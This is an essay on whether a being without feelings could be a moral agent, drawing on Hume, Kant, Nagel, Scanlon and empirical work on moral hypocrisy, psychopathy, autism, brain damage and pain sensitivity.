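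Something may still be missing when Owen has nothing to lose himself. Semler suggests that an agent without feelings might differ from us by having more desires about others than about itself, since it would feel no benefit from satisfying desires about itself. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, she argues that even if someone built an artificial moral agent without consciousness, its lack of feeling would give us reason to leave certain decisions to humans.

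### Kant on respect

The Humeans all agree that a desire must come from somewhere other than reasoning. Sinhababu makes this a separate part of his theory, where he says that reasoning can give us a new desire only if we started with a desire. Rationalists disagree, because they think that seeing what we ought to do can itself give us a new motive.

Kant agreed with Hume that human beings don't act on cold calculation alone, but he thought that one feeling, respect for the moral law, comes from reason. Suppose Ruth is tempted to carry on drilling and sees that she couldn't want everyone to treat their neighbours like that. According to the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), this thought checks her self-love and strikes down her high opinion of herself, which is unpleasant. But it also raises her in her own eyes, because the law that humbles her comes from her own reason. Kant wrote that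 his own mind bowed, whether he wanted it to or not, before a humble, ordinary man in whom he saw more honesty than in himself.

In Hume's account, the feeling comes first and gives reason a goal. In Kant's, Ruth feels respect because she has already recognised that the law binds her. Cureton and Hill, in *Kant on Virtue and the Virtues*, similarly suggest that guilt and indignation may be effects of a person's moral commitment rather than its causes. They add that someone who feels no sadness when innocent people suffer probably isn't committed to other people's happiness. That is a sensible way to judge most people, but it would be a poor test of Owen, who doesn't feel sad about his own misfortunes either.

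Kant scholars disagree about what the feeling of respect contributes to moral motivation. Andrews Reath thinks recognising the moral law is what moves us, and the feeling is how that recognition affects creatures like us. Richard McCarty thinks the feeling has to outweigh our temptations, much as one desire outweighs another. If Reath is right, an agent without the feeling might still have the motive to do her duty, but if McCarty is right, she would know her duty and still give in to the first strong temptation.

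Kant didn't think that every rational will needs a feeling, but he thought that human beings do. A perfect being, in his view, would neither have nor need the feeling of respect for the moral law. Its will would be what he called holy, which Cureton and Hill explain as having no inclinations against duty and necessarily willing what reason requires. For human beings, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that moral feeling is among the "subjective conditions of receptiveness to the concept of duty", and he wrote that a human being with none would be morally dead.

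Owen fits neither description. He has no feelings to tempt him, but he isn't holy, because he wants his shelves up and that can conflict with his duty. Kant offers no account of a will like that. Someone who accepts Kant's general picture could say that Owen needs a way for his duty to take priority over his other aims, and that in us the feeling of respect happens to give duty that priority. Someone who claims that nothing else could do so would need a further argument.

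### Nagel on future pain and other people's pain

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel tries to explain altruism without appealing to a special feeling. He begins with the care we take of our own future.

Suppose a dentist tells the man with the migraine that one of his teeth will be agony next week unless she treats it today. It doesn't hurt yet, and he feels no urge to visit the dentist and may even dread it. On a simple Humean view, he has a reason to let her treat it only if he now wants to be comfortable next week. Nagel thinks the reason comes first and the desire should follow from it. In his view, the pain will give the man a reason to want it gone when it comes, and because he is the same person next week as today, it already gives him a reason to prevent it.

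If the man agrees to have the tooth treated, he will want the treatment. Nagel grants that whenever we act deliberately, we have some desire to do what we do. But he distinguishes desires that simply come over us, like hunger, from desires we have because we see a reason. A hungry woman wants to go to the shop because she sees that she needs food. Similarly, the man wants treatment because he recognised a reason for it, so his desire can't explain why he had that reason.

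Someone who didn't care about their own pain next Thursday, just because it was next Thursday, would be failing to treat that day as being as real as today. Nagel thinks we make a parallel mistake when we ignore other people's pain.

In the parallel case of the drill, when the man had a migraine and his neighbours Ruth and Owen were drilling, he disliked the noise, but he also thought they had a reason to stop, and he would have resented it if they had carried on. The reason can't have been that the pain was his own, because to Ruth and Owen it was somebody else's. He must have been thinking that a person was in pain and that this gave anyone who could stop it a reason to do so. A month later he feels fine and is putting up a mirror, and now Ruth has the migraine. He and Ruth are each still one person among others, so if his pain gave them a reason to stop, hers gives him one, and he should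 put the drill down.

By altruism, Nagel means a willingness to act in consideration of other people's interests without needing a further motive. His argument doesn't rely on the man imagining Ruth's pain until he feels some of it, or on a general fondness for people. The man who carries on drilling may be sympathetic, but Nagel thinks he doesn't fully accept, when he decides what to do, that other people are as real as he is.

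An egoist can agree that Ruth is real and that her pain is as bad for her as his was for him, and still hold that each person has a reason to relieve only his own pain. He then has to give up his resentment, since on his view Ruth had no reason to stop drilling in March. He can say only that he wanted her to. This position is unattractive, and few people could maintain it during the drilling, but it isn't obviously confused. Nagel later gave up the claim that all reasons hold for everyone, but he still thought that pain gives reasons to other people as well as to the person who has it.

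A Humean can also reply that the man might accept every step of the argument and still go on drilling. Nagel thinks that accepting, in the full sense, that one has a reason to do something includes having some motivation to do it. Sinhababu would say that the argument can motivate only people who already had a desire to be fair or to help. Both would expect a decent neighbour to stop drilling, so we can't tell who is right by seeing him stop.

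Nagel and the Humeans disagree about whether reasoning can produce a desire from scratch, not about feelings. Nagel accepts that the man has a desire in the weak sense that he is motivated, and a functional Humean requires no more than that. Owen could be moved on either view. If Nagel is right, he might reason his way to a desire that covers other people, but if the Humeans are right, he would need to have started with one, as a child might get one from her upbringing or a machine from its makers.

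It is less clear whether Owen could follow Nagel's reasoning, which starts from the reasons a person finds in his own pain. Owen has never felt pain, so he would have to start elsewhere. Perhaps he thinks Ruth has a reason not to knock down his shelves while he is out, because he has a use for them. He could then see that his neighbour's wish for quiet gives others a reason too. But he would be treating the migraine as an obstacle to the man's plans, which is only part of what makes a migraine bad.

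### Scanlon on seeing a reason

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon uses thirst as an ordinary example of desire. A thirsty man has a dry throat, believes that a drink would be pleasant, and takes this as a reason to drink. Scanlon thinks that taking it as a reason is what motivates him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon's view is that the desires that move us are judgements about what we have reason to do.

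Scanlon also describes another sort of desire, which directs our attention. Someone who wants a new computer in this sense keeps noticing things that seem to count in favour of buying one, and he may do so even while judging that he has no good reason to buy it. For Scanlon, then, we can have such a desire without acting on it, and we don't need one for a judgement to move us. If Owen is rational, his judgement that the man's pain is a reason to stop drilling would be enough to explain why he stops.

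Scanlon's account depends heavily on the condition that the person is rational. A woman with severe depression may judge that she has every reason to get up and ring her sister, and still lie in bed. Scanlon can say that her judgement lacks the effect it would have in a fully rational person. A Humean will say that her case shows a judgement can't move someone once the desire has gone. Either way, her feelings and her motivation have faded together, which suggests that the two are closely connected in human beings. It doesn't show how they would be connected in someone built differently.

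### Batson's coin

Batson and his colleagues tested whether people's views about fairness move them when acting fairly means giving something up. In a 1997 study, each student had to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a student they wouldn't meet. One task offered a chance to earn raffle tickets. The other was dull and offered nothing. The researchers said that the other student, who didn't actually exist, would think the tasks had been assigned by chance. Sixteen out of twenty students gave themselves the task with the raffle tickets, though few of them said afterwards that this had been the moral thing to do.

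In the next version, the researchers told twenty more students that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin, and left them alone with a coin. Half of them flipped it. Nine of the ten who didn't flip gave themselves the better task, and so did nine of the ten who did. A fair coin would favor at least nine people out of ten only about 1% of the time, so some of them must have ignored the result or decided after the coin landed what heads had meant. Those who flipped still rated their actions as more moral than those who didn't flip rated theirs. When Batson's team later labelled the sides of the coin, people still cheated.

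Batson calls this moral hypocrisy, which he defines as wanting to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifice that being moral requires. The students could have been fooling themselves as much as anyone else, since nobody was watching. In a 1999 study, the researchers sat some students in front of a mirror to make them more aware of themselves and their standards. Of the students in this group who flipped the coin, exactly half gave themselves the better task.

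The first results fit Hume's view. The students knew what was fair, but most of them acted unfairly for a few raffle tickets. Still, these experiments show only that principles often fail to move people when they compete with self-interest, not that they never can. The mirror result even suggests that principles can move people who keep them in mind. But the mirror may have worked by making cheats feel ashamed, and the researchers didn't separate the two explanations. The groups were also very small, and someone who cheats over a raffle may be honest about something more important.

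If Semler is right that an agent without feelings might want less for itself, it would have less to be hypocritical about. But this depends on what else it wants. Owen, for example, wants shelves, and if he wanted them badly enough, he could learn to misread a coin toss in his own favor.

### Why people hid Jews from the Nazis

Raffle tickets are a small temptation, but Samuel and Pearl Oliner studied principle in situations where acting on it could mean death. They interviewed people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe. Samuel Oliner had survived as a boy in Poland because a Catholic woman helped him. Their book *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) compares 406 rescuers with 126 people who lived through the same events without rescuing anyone, and also draws on interviews with survivors.

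The Oliners classified rescuers by what first led them to help. They classed 37% as empathic, meaning that they responded to a person's distress, often when someone frightened or starving was standing in front of them. Another 52% were what they called normocentric, acting because a group or an authority that they felt bound to, such as a church, a family or the resistance, expected it of them. The remaining 11% were principled, and acted on their own convictions about justice or care without needing to be prompted by a victim's distress or by their group.

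About one rescuer in nine fits the description of someone moved by a principle. This makes it hard to claim that nobody does anything dangerous on principle. But these rescuers are far from a majority, so we should be cautious about advising people to rely on principle alone.

The 11% is a rough figure, and for our purposes it could be too low or too high. The Oliners classified the first act of help, but some rescuers hid people for years, and their reasons for continuing may have differed from their reasons for starting. Many of the normocentric rescuers may also have held the principles that their churches asked them to act on, since a priest's request has little effect on a parishioner who sees no merit in it. The Oliners found that rescuers were more likely than the comparison group to say their parents had taught them to apply their values to all human beings, which is close to what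 a principled value is.

However, the rescuers were describing decisions they had made some forty years earlier, and many had since received public honours for them. Their accounts may be more orderly than their reasons were at the time. When Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' data, they also found that people were much more likely to help if someone asked them to, so motives explain only part of why some people became rescuers and others didn't.

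Above all, nobody in the study lacked feelings, so patients with impaired emotions are a closer test. A woman who hid a family on principle was probably frightened whenever a lorry stopped in her street. Her principle was strong enough to overcome that fear, but feelings she didn't mention or didn't notice may also have moved her, such as anger at the occupiers or the calm benevolence that Hume thought people mistake for reason.

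## What psychopathy, autism and brain damage show

Psychopaths are the best-known example of people who seem to feel little for others. Clinicians usually diagnose them with a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare, which covers shallow emotions and lack of remorse as well as lying, impulsiveness and early crime. Bollard's *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (2013) retells the case of Pete, a seventeen-year-old whom the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described. When Pete's mother, who was ill and visibly in pain, asked him to get some things from the shops, he refused, and his indifference shocked her.

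People like Pete are the basis of a popular argument for sentimentalism. Psychopaths tend to reason well. Wonderly notes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that they typically score average or better on intelligence tests and that many are skilled manipulators. But they feel little for other people and often treat them appallingly. If good reasoning were enough to make someone moral, psychopaths would be moral. Since they aren't, sentimentalists conclude that morality must depend on the feeling psychopaths lack.

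Some of this conclusion follows from how psychopathy is diagnosed. A man who felt nothing for anyone, but kept his promises and had never broken the law, would score too low on Hare's checklist to count as a psychopath. If people like Owen exist, researchers won't find them by studying diagnosed psychopaths.

### Blair's account of how feeling teaches morality

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair suggested that people have a "violence inhibition mechanism", which would explain why those who don't respond to distress behave badly. He borrowed the idea from studies of animals. When a dog that is losing a fight bares its throat, the winner usually stops attacking.

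A small boy hits his sister, and her crying stops him and makes him feel bad. After this has happened many times, the thought of hitting her feels bad even before she cries. He comes to think of hitting as wrong in itself, whether or not his parents forbid it. A boy without this mechanism could still learn that hitting gets him sent to his room, but his sister's crying wouldn't stop him.

This requires less than affective empathy, because the boy only has to find his sister's crying unpleasant, as he might find a fire alarm. He needn't feel what she feels or work out what she is thinking.

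Blair tested his theory with a task that psychologists had designed for children. As Levy's *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) explains, an experimenter asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Young children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that pulling hair would be wrong whatever the teacher said. In a later paper, Blair says that healthy children begin to draw this distinction at 39 months.

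Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths tended to treat every rule as a moral one, saying that even talking in class would be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Blair had expected them to treat every rule as a convention. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders did when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair concluded that the psychopaths couldn't tell moral rules from conventional ones, and suggested that they called everything wrong to show the staff that they had reformed.

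He may have been right about their motive, but if so, the test is weak evidence of what they understood. A man who hopes to leave a secure hospital has good reason to sound strict, whatever he thinks about talking in class. In 1997 Blair's team used a measure that is harder to fake, how much offenders sweated as they looked at photographs. Psychopaths responded less than the other offenders to photographs of people in distress, but about as strongly to threatening ones. They seemed to lack one particular response rather than emotion in general.

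### Nichols's case against rationalism

In *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols used Blair's findings to argue against rationalism, the view that moral judgement comes from reason. If rationalism were true, he argued, people who are bad at moral judgement should have a defect in their reasoning. One candidate was difficulty taking another person's perspective, an ability that is important in arguments like Nagel's. But psychopaths can have this ability, and use it well, while Blair had found that autistic children, who often find perspective-taking difficult, could still tell moral rules from conventional ones. Low intelligence didn't explain the results either. Nichols concluded that the psychopaths' defect was emotional.

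On his own theory, moral judgement needs both knowledge of a set of rules and an emotional reaction to what some of those rules forbid. The reaction makes breaking those rules seem wrong even if someone permits it. He tested this with disgust. People read about a dinner guest who spat in his glass of water before drinking it, and most said this would be wrong even if the host had permitted it. Those who were less easily disgusted were more likely to say it would be acceptable with the host's permission.

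This is good evidence that feelings can make a rule seem independent of authority. It is less clear that feelings help anyone understand morality, because the guest harmed nobody by spitting in his own water. A rationalist could say that the disgusted readers were mistaken, and that someone who felt no disgust would have judged the case better.

### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Nichols's argument depends on psychopaths being bad at moral judgement, which later research made doubtful. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl gave a version of Blair's task to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. They had the prisoners sort the acts into moral and conventional wrongs, so prisoners could no longer do well by calling everything wrong. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others.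 Some components of psychopathy predicted performance, but so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

A prisoner could sort the acts correctly by remembering what other people call wrong. Brain scans suggest that something like this may happen. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that people high in psychopathy seem to rely more on abstract reasoning and general knowledge when they make moral decisions, while others rely more on emotion. The scans don't show that the psychopath's judgement is defective, because a person who reaches the right answer by reasoning is doing what rationalists recommend. A sentimentalist might disagree and say that the psychopath is only reciting.

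Knowing what is wrong may also have little effect on what a person would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) studied 102 students. Those with stronger psychopathic traits differed from the rest in what they said they would do in a dilemma, but not in what they judged acceptable. But an online study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, suggests that people high in psychopathy differ both in their personal standards and in their understanding of society's standards.

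If psychopaths mostly know what is wrong and do it anyway, they are better evidence for Hume's claim about motivation than for Nichols's claim about judgement. Pete knew that his mother was in pain and presumably knew that sons ought to help, but this did not motivate him to go to the shops.

### What else psychopaths lack

Rationalists can reply that psychopaths don't reason as well as they seem to. In 1987 the psychologist Joseph Newman and his colleagues had prisoners play a card game for money. At first almost every card won, but the odds got steadily worse until every card lost. Psychopaths went on playing long after other prisoners had stopped. When they had to wait five seconds after each card and look at their results so far, they stopped about as sensibly as the other prisoners.

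Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired, so rationalists can explain psychopaths' immorality just as well as sentimentalists can. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also finds rationalism compatible with the evidence. The card game fits Nagel's view particularly well, because he thought ignoring other people's pain is like ignoring one's own future, and psychopaths often do both.

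Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, prefers a different defence. He accepts that emotion may be involved in responding to reasons, including non-moral ones. A psychopath's missing emotions would then be part of what is wrong with his reasoning. This preserves the claim that morality is based on reason, but it doesn't help Owen much. If human beings need emotion to respond properly to any reason, a man with none might have trouble responding to his own interests as well as other people's.

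Psychopaths are callous, impulsive and bad at learning from losses, and they often had violent childhoods, so their bad behaviour doesn't show which of these is responsible. People who lacked empathy but reasoned carefully would make a better test, and some philosophers thought they had found such a group.

### Kennett's argument from autism

Psychologists had often said that autistic people lack empathy too. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, pointed out that they don't seem to be amoral, and many care a great deal about fairness and duty. If a lack of empathy made psychopaths amoral, it should make autistic people amoral too, so Kennett thought psychopaths must be amoral for some other reason.

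One of her examples was the autistic writer Jim Sinclair, who once met a grief-stricken person sobbing too hard to answer questions. Sinclair could see that the person was upset and that some response would be better than none, but had no idea which, and eventually realised that the person needed to be touched. Kennett saw in this a concern to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be. Another example was Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist who kept a mental library of "videotapes" of how people had behaved. She replayed them until she could predict what someone would do in a similar situation.

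Kennett argued that autistic people's moral thinking supports Kant over Hume. She thought "reverence for reason" moved them, and she argued that psychopaths lack it.

Bollard doubts that these stories reveal anyone's motives. Sinclair might have touched the crying person because it was right, because people normally do that and standing out is uncomfortable, or because the tears were moving. Kant would count only the first motive as respect for duty. Grandin's library also shows how she learned what people would do but not why she wanted to know, since a swindler could keep the same library.

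### Whether autistic people lack empathy

The philosopher Elisa Aaltola objected in 2014 that Kennett had treated two kinds of empathy as one. In Aaltola's view, autism mainly affects cognitive empathy and psychopathy mainly affects affective empathy. Psychopaths notice that someone is upset but don't care, whereas autistic people may fail to notice but often care as much as anyone once they do.

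Bollard makes the same objection and supports it with experiments. In one, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than the others to notice, but those who did notice reacted emotionally and comforted the parent as often as the other children. In another experiment, autistic adults had trouble telling from photographs what people were feeling, but when the researchers told them, they responded about as emotionally as everyone else.

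She also describes Jerry, an autistic fourteen-year-old who left his family during a day trip and walked ten miles back to their hotel. His family searched for him frantically all day. It would be unfair to call this callous, because Jerry hadn't realised that they would worry.

In *Cold hearts and dark minds*, Shukla and Upadhyay (2025) combined fourteen studies of 5,328 people from the general population and found that psychopathic traits went with lower affective empathy. The average correlation was only −0.35, so plenty of people must have little affective empathy without being especially psychopathic. Findings about cognitive empathy depend on how researchers measure it. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, people with stronger psychopathic traits rated themselves as worse at understanding others, but psychopathic traits weren't related to scores on a task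 that tested this.

Aaltola compares psychopaths with autistic people and concludes that affective empathy, or feeling for others, is central to moral agency. On this account, psychopaths understand others without feeling for them and behave badly, while autistic people, who do feel for others, behave well even though they don't always understand them.

Some autistic writers and researchers object to describing autism as a deficit in any kind of empathy, and the description can do harm. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), by an autistic author, questions the claim that autistic people are deficient as moral agents because they lack the empathy that moral agents need. It attributes this claim to Deborah Barnbaum's book *The Ethics of Autism*.

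One reason to doubt that autism itself weakens the response to other people's pain is alexithymia, which is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. About half of autistic people have it, compared with about one in twenty other people. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and his colleagues scanned autistic and non-autistic people while someone close to them received painful stimulation. Activity in the insula was weaker in people with more alexithymia, whether or not they were autistic. Once the researchers allowed for alexithymia, autism made no difference to this activity. So earlier researchers may have mistaken an effect of alexithymia for an effect of autism.

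Another reason is that misunderstanding can be mutual. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that autistic people struggle to read non-autistic people partly because the two groups experience the world differently, and that non-autistic people are often just as bad at reading them. He called this the double empathy problem. If an autistic woman and her colleague each fail to see that the other is upset, it is odd to treat only her failure as a symptom.

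Early experiments supported Milton. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and her colleagues had people pass a story from person to person along a chain. Chains of autistic people preserved the story as well as chains of non-autistic people did, while chains that mixed the two groups lost more of it. But when the team repeated the experiment with 311 people in 2025, the mixed chains did just as well as the others. The new result still counts against a general autistic deficit in communication, but it doesn't support the idea that the difficulty arises when autistic and non-autistic people communicate with each other.

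### What survives of Kennett's argument

Kennett's argument depends on autistic people lacking the same thing as psychopaths, and they don't. But autism doesn't fully support her critics either. If most autistic people have ordinary feelings for others, their conscientiousness doesn't show that someone could be good without such feelings, or that the feelings are what make them good, because either trait could be the essential one.

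Kennett is still right on a smaller point, that quick intuition about other people's feelings can't be necessary for treating them well. Sinclair didn't know what the crying person needed but worked it out, more slowly than the many people who often just put an arm round someone and might find it hard to say why. People who doubt their intuition may even ask more questions, which is often a good idea when caring for someone who is ill.

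Bollard agrees that moral agents need reverence for reason but doubts that it is enough. She suggests that affective empathy helps us notice when someone is in pain, much as defenders of shared pain say a wince does. This fits Kant's advice to visit sickrooms rather than avoid them. If she is right, Owen's insensitivity is a serious handicap, though he might still be moved by what other people tell him.

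### Psychopathic traits and people's own pain

A simpler explanation for psychopaths' lack of concern might be that they hardly feel their own injuries and so don't think other people's matter much. This explanation would give felt pain a larger role in kindness than Blair's does, since a boy can dislike his sister's crying without having been hurt himself.

*Pain sensitivity mediates the relationship between empathy for pain and psychopathic traits* (Atanassova, Brazil and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the idea on 74 people from the general population. The participants answered questions about their personalities, experienced several kinds of pain, and rated how painful the situations in a set of photographs would be. Those with stronger psychopathic traits were less sensitive to electric shocks, and those less sensitive to shocks rated the situations as less painful. In the researchers'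 statistical model, psychopathic traits were linked to lower ratings of other people's pain through this lower sensitivity.

*People with psychopathic traits feel less pain* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that psychopathic traits were unrelated to how people coped with other kinds of pain, caused by cold water or pressure. If a dulled sense of pain made people callous, we would expect a link there too, not only with shocks. The researchers also didn't change anyone's sensitivity to pain, so another trait, such as fearlessness, might make people both tolerate shocks and react less to photographs of injured hands. A statistical model can show that the data fit one order of causes, but they may fit another order equally well.

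Other research is just as mixed. In *A systematic review investigating a tolerance for pain and empathy*, Alshukri, Blinkhorn and colleagues (2024) reviewed eight studies of the general population, with 573 participants in all. Some studies linked psychopathic traits to greater tolerance of pressure or shocks, usually with correlations of about 0.3, but the one study that used cold found no link. In a separate cold-water experiment with 110 undergraduates, those with stronger psychopathic traits tolerated less pain than the rest.

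The studies in the review generally found that callous people's brains responded less to other people's pain. But two of the studies found no relation between psychopathic traits and how much pain people thought someone else was in, and another found only a weak one, for meanness. *Individual differences in the empathic experience of pain* similarly reports that more callous participants had weaker brain responses to pictures of pain but rated the pain no lower. If this pattern holds, callous people may know how bad other people's pain is but lack interest in it.

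Most of the participants in the review were students, and few of them can have been like Pete. Alshukri and colleagues deliberately left out studies of prisoners and patients, so the results describe slightly callous people and may not apply to psychopaths. Most of the samples were also too small to detect modest effects reliably.

Alshukri, Lyons and colleagues screened 369 students for *Psychopathy, pain, and pain empathy* (2024) and compared 23 who scored very high in psychopathy with 26 who scored very low. According to Liverpool John Moores University's *Do psychopaths experience pain differently?*, the groups described their own pain differently but didn't differ in how much they sweated. People high in psychopathy may care less about pain, or like to seem tough, even if their nerves are just as responsive.

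More pain doesn't reliably make people kinder, either. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, people who found their chronic pain more unpleasant reported less concern for others. That group was also small, and the pain may have worn them out. But this result and the ordinary empathy reported by people born unable to feel pain in Danziger's study are both hard to reconcile with the idea that concern grows with how much we suffer.

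### Losing emotion early and late

Cases of brain damage can help distinguish the feelings people need to learn morality from those they need to practise it. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead just above the eyes, helps connect what we know about a choice with how we feel about it. Some people suffer damage to this area as adults, after learning right from wrong in the usual way, and a few suffer it as babies.

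The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a man he called Elliot, who had been a good husband and a successful employee until he developed a brain tumour in his thirties. After surgeons removed it along with damaged tissue, he still did well on intelligence tests, but he made one bad decision after another and lost his job, his savings and his marriage. Pictures of disasters barely affected him, and he noticed that things he once felt strongly about no longer moved him. Yet he could still competently discuss moral problems such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife.

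Patients like Elliot judge some things differently from other people. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and his colleagues tested six people who had suffered damage to this region as adults. The patients were unusually willing to approve of killing one person to save several, for instance by smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. But they rejected killing for purely selfish reasons, as other people did, so they hadn't lost the idea that other people matter.

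Acting on that idea may be harder for them. In 2024 Patricia Lockwood and her colleagues asked people to squeeze a handgrip to win money, either for themselves or for a stranger. Twenty-five people with damage to this region were less willing than healthy people, or people with damage elsewhere in the brain, to make an effort for the stranger. So adults can keep much of their moral knowledge after such damage and still lose some of their motivation to help.

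Damage in infancy seems to do more harm. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and their colleagues described a 20-year-old woman whose head had been run over by a car when she was fifteen months old, and a 23-year-old man who had lost part of his brain in tumour surgery at three months. Both had recovered well at first and grown up in stable homes, with brothers and sisters who behaved normally. By adolescence both were stealing, lying and attacking people, and neither seemed to feel guilty. Punishment made little difference. Given moral problems like those Elliot had handled easily, the two reasoned like children and mainly considered whether someone would get into trouble.

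People may need feeling to learn morality but manage with much less once they have learned it. That would fit Blair's story about the boy and his sister, and the doctor who no longer needs her grief to treat patients. A 2014 study by Bradley Taber-Thomas and his colleagues gives this idea some support. People who had suffered damage to this region in childhood were more likely than others to approve of harming someone for selfish reasons, and the effect was stronger the earlier the damage had occurred.

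However, besides producing feelings, the region helps people learn from the results of their choices, and a child who can't learn from punishment will have trouble with manners and money as well as morals. The woman and the man in Anderson's report had all these troubles, and they still had some emotion. Early damage can also disturb the growth of the rest of the brain. Two patients are too few to show whether the harm came from reduced feeling, poor learning or disturbed brain growth.

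Elliot is the most like Owen of these patients, and his case is encouraging in one way, because he could still think sensibly about right and wrong when he felt very little. But he had learned to do this while he still had ordinary feelings. He was also bad at looking after himself, which supports Coates's view that emotion helps people respond to reasons in general. Someone who had never had any feelings would have to acquire his values in some other way, and no patient in this literature has done that.

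### A woman with little pain or anxiety

Abdella Habib and his colleagues reported a very different case in 2019. Their patient, a 66-year-old Scottish woman, needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation that is usually quite painful. Over the years she had suffered cuts, burns and fractures with little or no pain, and sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. She said she never panicked and had stayed calm in a recent car accident. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

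Habib's team found that she had an unusual deletion near a gene called FAAH and a common variant of the gene itself. FAAH codes for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which affects pain and mood, and her blood contained much more anandamide than usual. The researchers thought this probably explained her condition, though one case isn't enough to prove it.

The report doesn't show whether she is exceptionally kind. It is about pain and genetics, and includes no measure of her empathy or of how she treated other people. Her scores don't show that she can't suffer, either, since the questionnaires cover symptoms over the previous two weeks, and someone who was untroubled during that time may still have grieved for a parent. She doesn't lack affect, as she told the researchers that eating a Scotch bonnet chilli left a pleasant glow in her mouth.

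## Whether help given on principle has full moral worth

Suppose Owen stops drilling because he understands that his drill is hurting the man next door, but he feels nothing himself. He has done the right thing, but he may not deserve as much credit as Ruth. Many people would rather have a neighbor who winces at their pain. Kant took almost the opposite view in a short passage about helping others, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant and whether he was right.

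### Kant's three helpers

The passage comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant leads up to it with the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. The shopkeeper does this because it is good for business, and Kant thinks we can easily see that he isn't acting from duty. It is harder to judge someone who does the right thing and also enjoys it.

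Kant's first helper is a sympathetic man who delights in spreading joy, without vanity or wanting anything in return. Kant says his help is amiable and in line with duty but has no true moral worth, and that it "deserves praise and encouragement, but not esteem". Then the man suffers a grief that takes up all his attention, and other people's distress no longer touches him. He drags himself out of this numbness and helps anyway, purely because it is his duty. Kant says his help now has moral worth for the first time.

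The last helper is an honest man with a cold temperament. Kant suggests that he may be indifferent to other people's sufferings because he bears his own patiently and expects others to do the same. If he helps from duty, he shows what Kant considers the highest worth of character. He is rather like Owen, but he has sufferings of his own, so Kant was imagining a man with little sympathy rather than one with no feelings.

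Kant withholds esteem from the first man because he thinks sympathy leads to right action only by luck. He compares it to a love of honour. A rich man who wants to be admired may build a hospital. This happens to help the sick, but he would have built a racecourse if people had admired that more. Barbara Herman, a leading interpreter of Kant, gives an example in which sympathy goes wrong. A kind-hearted man feels an urge to help someone he sees struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night, but that person is a thief.

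Kant calls right action from such motives "contingent and precarious", and Weber (2003), in *The Motive of Duty and the Nature of Emotions*, finds two complaints in the phrase. The motive is precarious because it may produce a wrong action next time, and the right action is contingent because it was right only by coincidence, even this time. A perfectly reliable motive could still be open to the second complaint. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, imagines a world in which the pursuit of profit always leads to fair prices. A shopkeeper who seeks profit there would never cheat anyone, but he would still deserve no moral credit, because he wouldn't be responding to what makes the prices fair.

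The conclusion is easier to accept than it should be because the first man Kant describes enjoys other people's contentment insofar as it is his own work. Someone who likes to cause smiles is less admirable than someone who just wants a sick person to be comfortable, and many sympathetic people are of the second kind. In Batson's experiments, women who felt concern for Elaine offered to take her electric shocks even though they could have left. Arpaly also points out that a person who feels satisfied after helping someone needn't have helped for the sake of that feeling. Kant's conclusion may therefore be true of the man he describes without being true of Ruth.

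But he wouldn't have agreed that help from duty is a poor substitute for love. He argues that the biblical command to love our neighbour must mean helping people from duty, even people we dislike, because nobody can feel love on command. He calls this "practical" love and says it lies in the will.

### Whether Ruth loses credit for wincing

Kant may have taken away the man's sympathy only to let us see what else could move him. Ruth could then get credit even if her wince helped her to stop, though Kant's remark about worth appearing "for the first time" seems to imply otherwise. Similarly, if a friend visits us in January, when we can't use our swimming pool, that suggests she values our company, but it doesn't mean she came only for the pool in July. Cureton and Hill read Kant in roughly this way. On their reading, a good will is most evident in someone who has no inclination to do her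 duty, but someone who has that inclination can also act from a good will, provided she doesn't rely on the inclination.

*Kant on Sympathy and Moral Motives* (Borges, 2002) describes Richard Henson's 1979 suggestion that Kant had two ideas of moral worth. One resembles a citation for bravery in battle, which an action earns only if duty was the agent's sole motive. The other resembles a report that a soldier is fit for service, which an action can earn even if the agent had other motives, as long as respect for duty was among them and would have been enough by itself. Henson found the battle citation in the *Groundwork* and the fitness report in Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*. He added that even the battle citation doesn't commit Kant to preferring a grieving helper to a cheerful one, all things considered, just as an army can give medals for bravery without wanting more battles.

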